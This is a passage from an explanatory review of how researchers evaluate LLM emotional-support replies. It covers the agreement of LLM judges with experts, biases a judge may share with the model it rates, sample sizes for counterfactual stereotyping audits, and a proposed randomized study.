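Plain accuracy against a single label can therefore be higher for the model that uses a narrower range of strategies. The proficiency score $Q$ averages over strategies, so a model gains less by always choosing the same one. But $Q$ and the preference bias score $B$ both still count reasonable alternatives to the labelled strategy as errors.

Bai and colleagues gave partial credit when a model's sequence overlapped with the human one, but this raised DeepSeek-R1's score only from 4.05% to 4.4% and still used one supporter's reply as the standard. Researchers would have a better test if they asked several supporters which strategies they would accept at each point, counted any widely accepted one as correct, and measured variety separately.

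### When LLM judges agree with experts

Few studies can have several experts read every reply, so many use an LLM judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested LLM judges on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own questions about empathy, 21 in all. Three experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each gave 1,050 ratings. The models received guidance and three expert-scored examples. Crowdworkers also rated the conversations for comparison.

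The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives score $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. A weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the difference between scores is squared, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

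The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' middle rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and that rating. The results varied greatly by question:

| Question | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supporter encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does the supporter give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
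| Does the supporter validate emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Does the reply communicate understanding? (EPITOME's "interpretation") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Does the supporter dismiss emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

This is good evidence that an LLM can judge visible behaviour such as asking a question, but much weaker evidence for its judgements about dismissal, which matter most when cheerful comfort doesn't suit the person. Zhan and colleagues' MINT models scored 1.00 and 1.01 out of 5 for dismissing emotions, almost the lowest possible, but an LLM judge gave those scores too. That judge wasn't Gemini and agreed well with experts on the overall score, so it may have judged dismissal better.

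Human supporters wrote all the replies in the study, so it can't show how the judges would treat text from models. The three experts were also authors of the paper, and two had trained together, which may have made their ratings more alike.

Agreement with experts also differs from agreement with the person seeking support. On six questions that seekers also answered, crowdworkers' agreement with the seekers was 0.33 and experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously, which would make their ratings look alike. Still, a judge that matches experts may be a poor guide to how a reply feels to the person who receives it.

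### A judge with the same preferences

Some errors by judges are easy to find. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, and it chose the second set 87.0% of the time, even after they randomly swapped the order. They solved this by having it score each set separately.

A preference that the judge shares with the tested model is harder to detect, because changing the order of the replies has no effect on it. If both favour familiar comfort, the judge will rate stock replies above less usual ones that are equally helpful. A method that made replies more varied could then seem to make them worse.

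A judge that shares the model's stereotypes could hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model blames immigrants' distress on their immigration status in 10% of replies, and blames majority users' distress on their identity in 1%. If the judge accepts half of the attributions to immigration status as insight but recognises 90% of those to a majority identity, it will report rates of 5% and 0.9%, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 9.

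Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The three models in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, which could reflect shared skill, shared error or both. A counterfactual audit would be more informative. Researchers could change the identity in both the seeker's message and the reply's claim about it, then ask the judge whether the message supports the claim. If the judge accepts "your immigration status is adding to your stress" but rejects "being a teacher is adding to your stress", when neither message complains about the identity it mentions, the judge has the same fault as the model it is evaluating.

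### What counterfactual audits leave out

If researchers change one detail in a message and collect enough replies to rule out chance, they can establish that the detail caused a difference between the replies. But the altered message may be one that nobody would write. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change if the identity appeared elsewhere in the message or had more context. Their audit also used only messages whose writers had not mentioned their identity, and people who do mention it may write about different troubles.

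Rare faults need large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent replies needed in each group is about

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting the gap between 0.5% and 4.6% that Goel and colleagues found for Gemini would take about 230 replies per group. A gap between 1% and 2% would need about 2,300. A small audit can also miss a fault entirely. If a fault affects 2% of replies, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it.

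Most audits also stop after one reply. A seeker could answer, "My visa is fine, it's the rent I'm worried about." One model might drop its assumption and help with the rent, while another might return to immigration two turns later. These audits would give both models the same score, although the second would be more tiring to talk to.

When an identity is invented, researchers also cannot check whether an unsupported claim is true. They could if they recruited people who really have that identity and asked them to explain the cause in private, before any model replies.

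### One test for both faults

A combined test could recruit 1,200 adults with an everyday problem, half of them immigrants. Before chatting with a language model, each would privately record what had happened, how they felt, what they thought had caused it and what kind of help they wanted. The researchers would ask a random half of each group to mention where they had moved from, in their own words and wherever it fitted. They would exclude people in crisis, provide access to human support and let anyone stop at any time.

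They would then assign people at random to one of four supporters, with 300 in each group:

- a current model
- the same model with an instruction to vary its tactics when the seeker's needs change
- the same model with an instruction to ask before suggesting a cause
- trained human peers, each of whom supports at least ten people

Each participant would have three conversations over a month, and the models would continue from their own earlier replies. With 300 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations between any two supporters.

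| Outcome | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Repetition | How often tactics carry over between turns, within a conversation and between conversations with different people |
| Stereotyping | How often the supporter suggests a cause that the seeker hadn't mentioned, and whether the private account supports it |
| Correction | Whether the supporter drops a wrong suggestion after the seeker rejects it |
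| Effect on the seeker | Whether the reply suited them, how distressed they are after the chat and a week later, and whether they choose to return |

To measure repetition, researchers would compare each of a supporter's turns with its previous turn to the same person, then with a turn from the same stage of a conversation with someone else. If 55% of tactics matched in the first comparison and 47% in the second, the 47% would measure how similarly the supporter treats different people. The extra eight percentage points would measure how much more it repeats itself within a conversation.

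The live conversations would contain too few stereotypes for a precise estimate. With permission, the researchers could therefore take the 600 opening messages that mention a move and create two versions of each, such as "since I moved here from Lagos" and "since I moved here from Leeds". If each model replied five times to every message, it would produce 3,000 replies for each version. Replies to the same message resemble one another, so the analysis would have to treat them as a group, and the 3,000 would provide less information than 3,000 independent replies.

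Clinicians and immigrants would check every reply that an LLM judge flagged and a large random sample of those it cleared, without knowing which supporter had written them. The sample of cleared replies would show how many stereotypes the judge had missed.

Testing the two instructions separately would show which change helps. If people returned more often to the model that varied its tactics but were just as distressed a week later, less repetition would have made the chatbot more appealing but its support no more effective. If the model that asked first made fewer false assumptions but people found its questions tiresome, developers would need to find a way for it to ask fewer.
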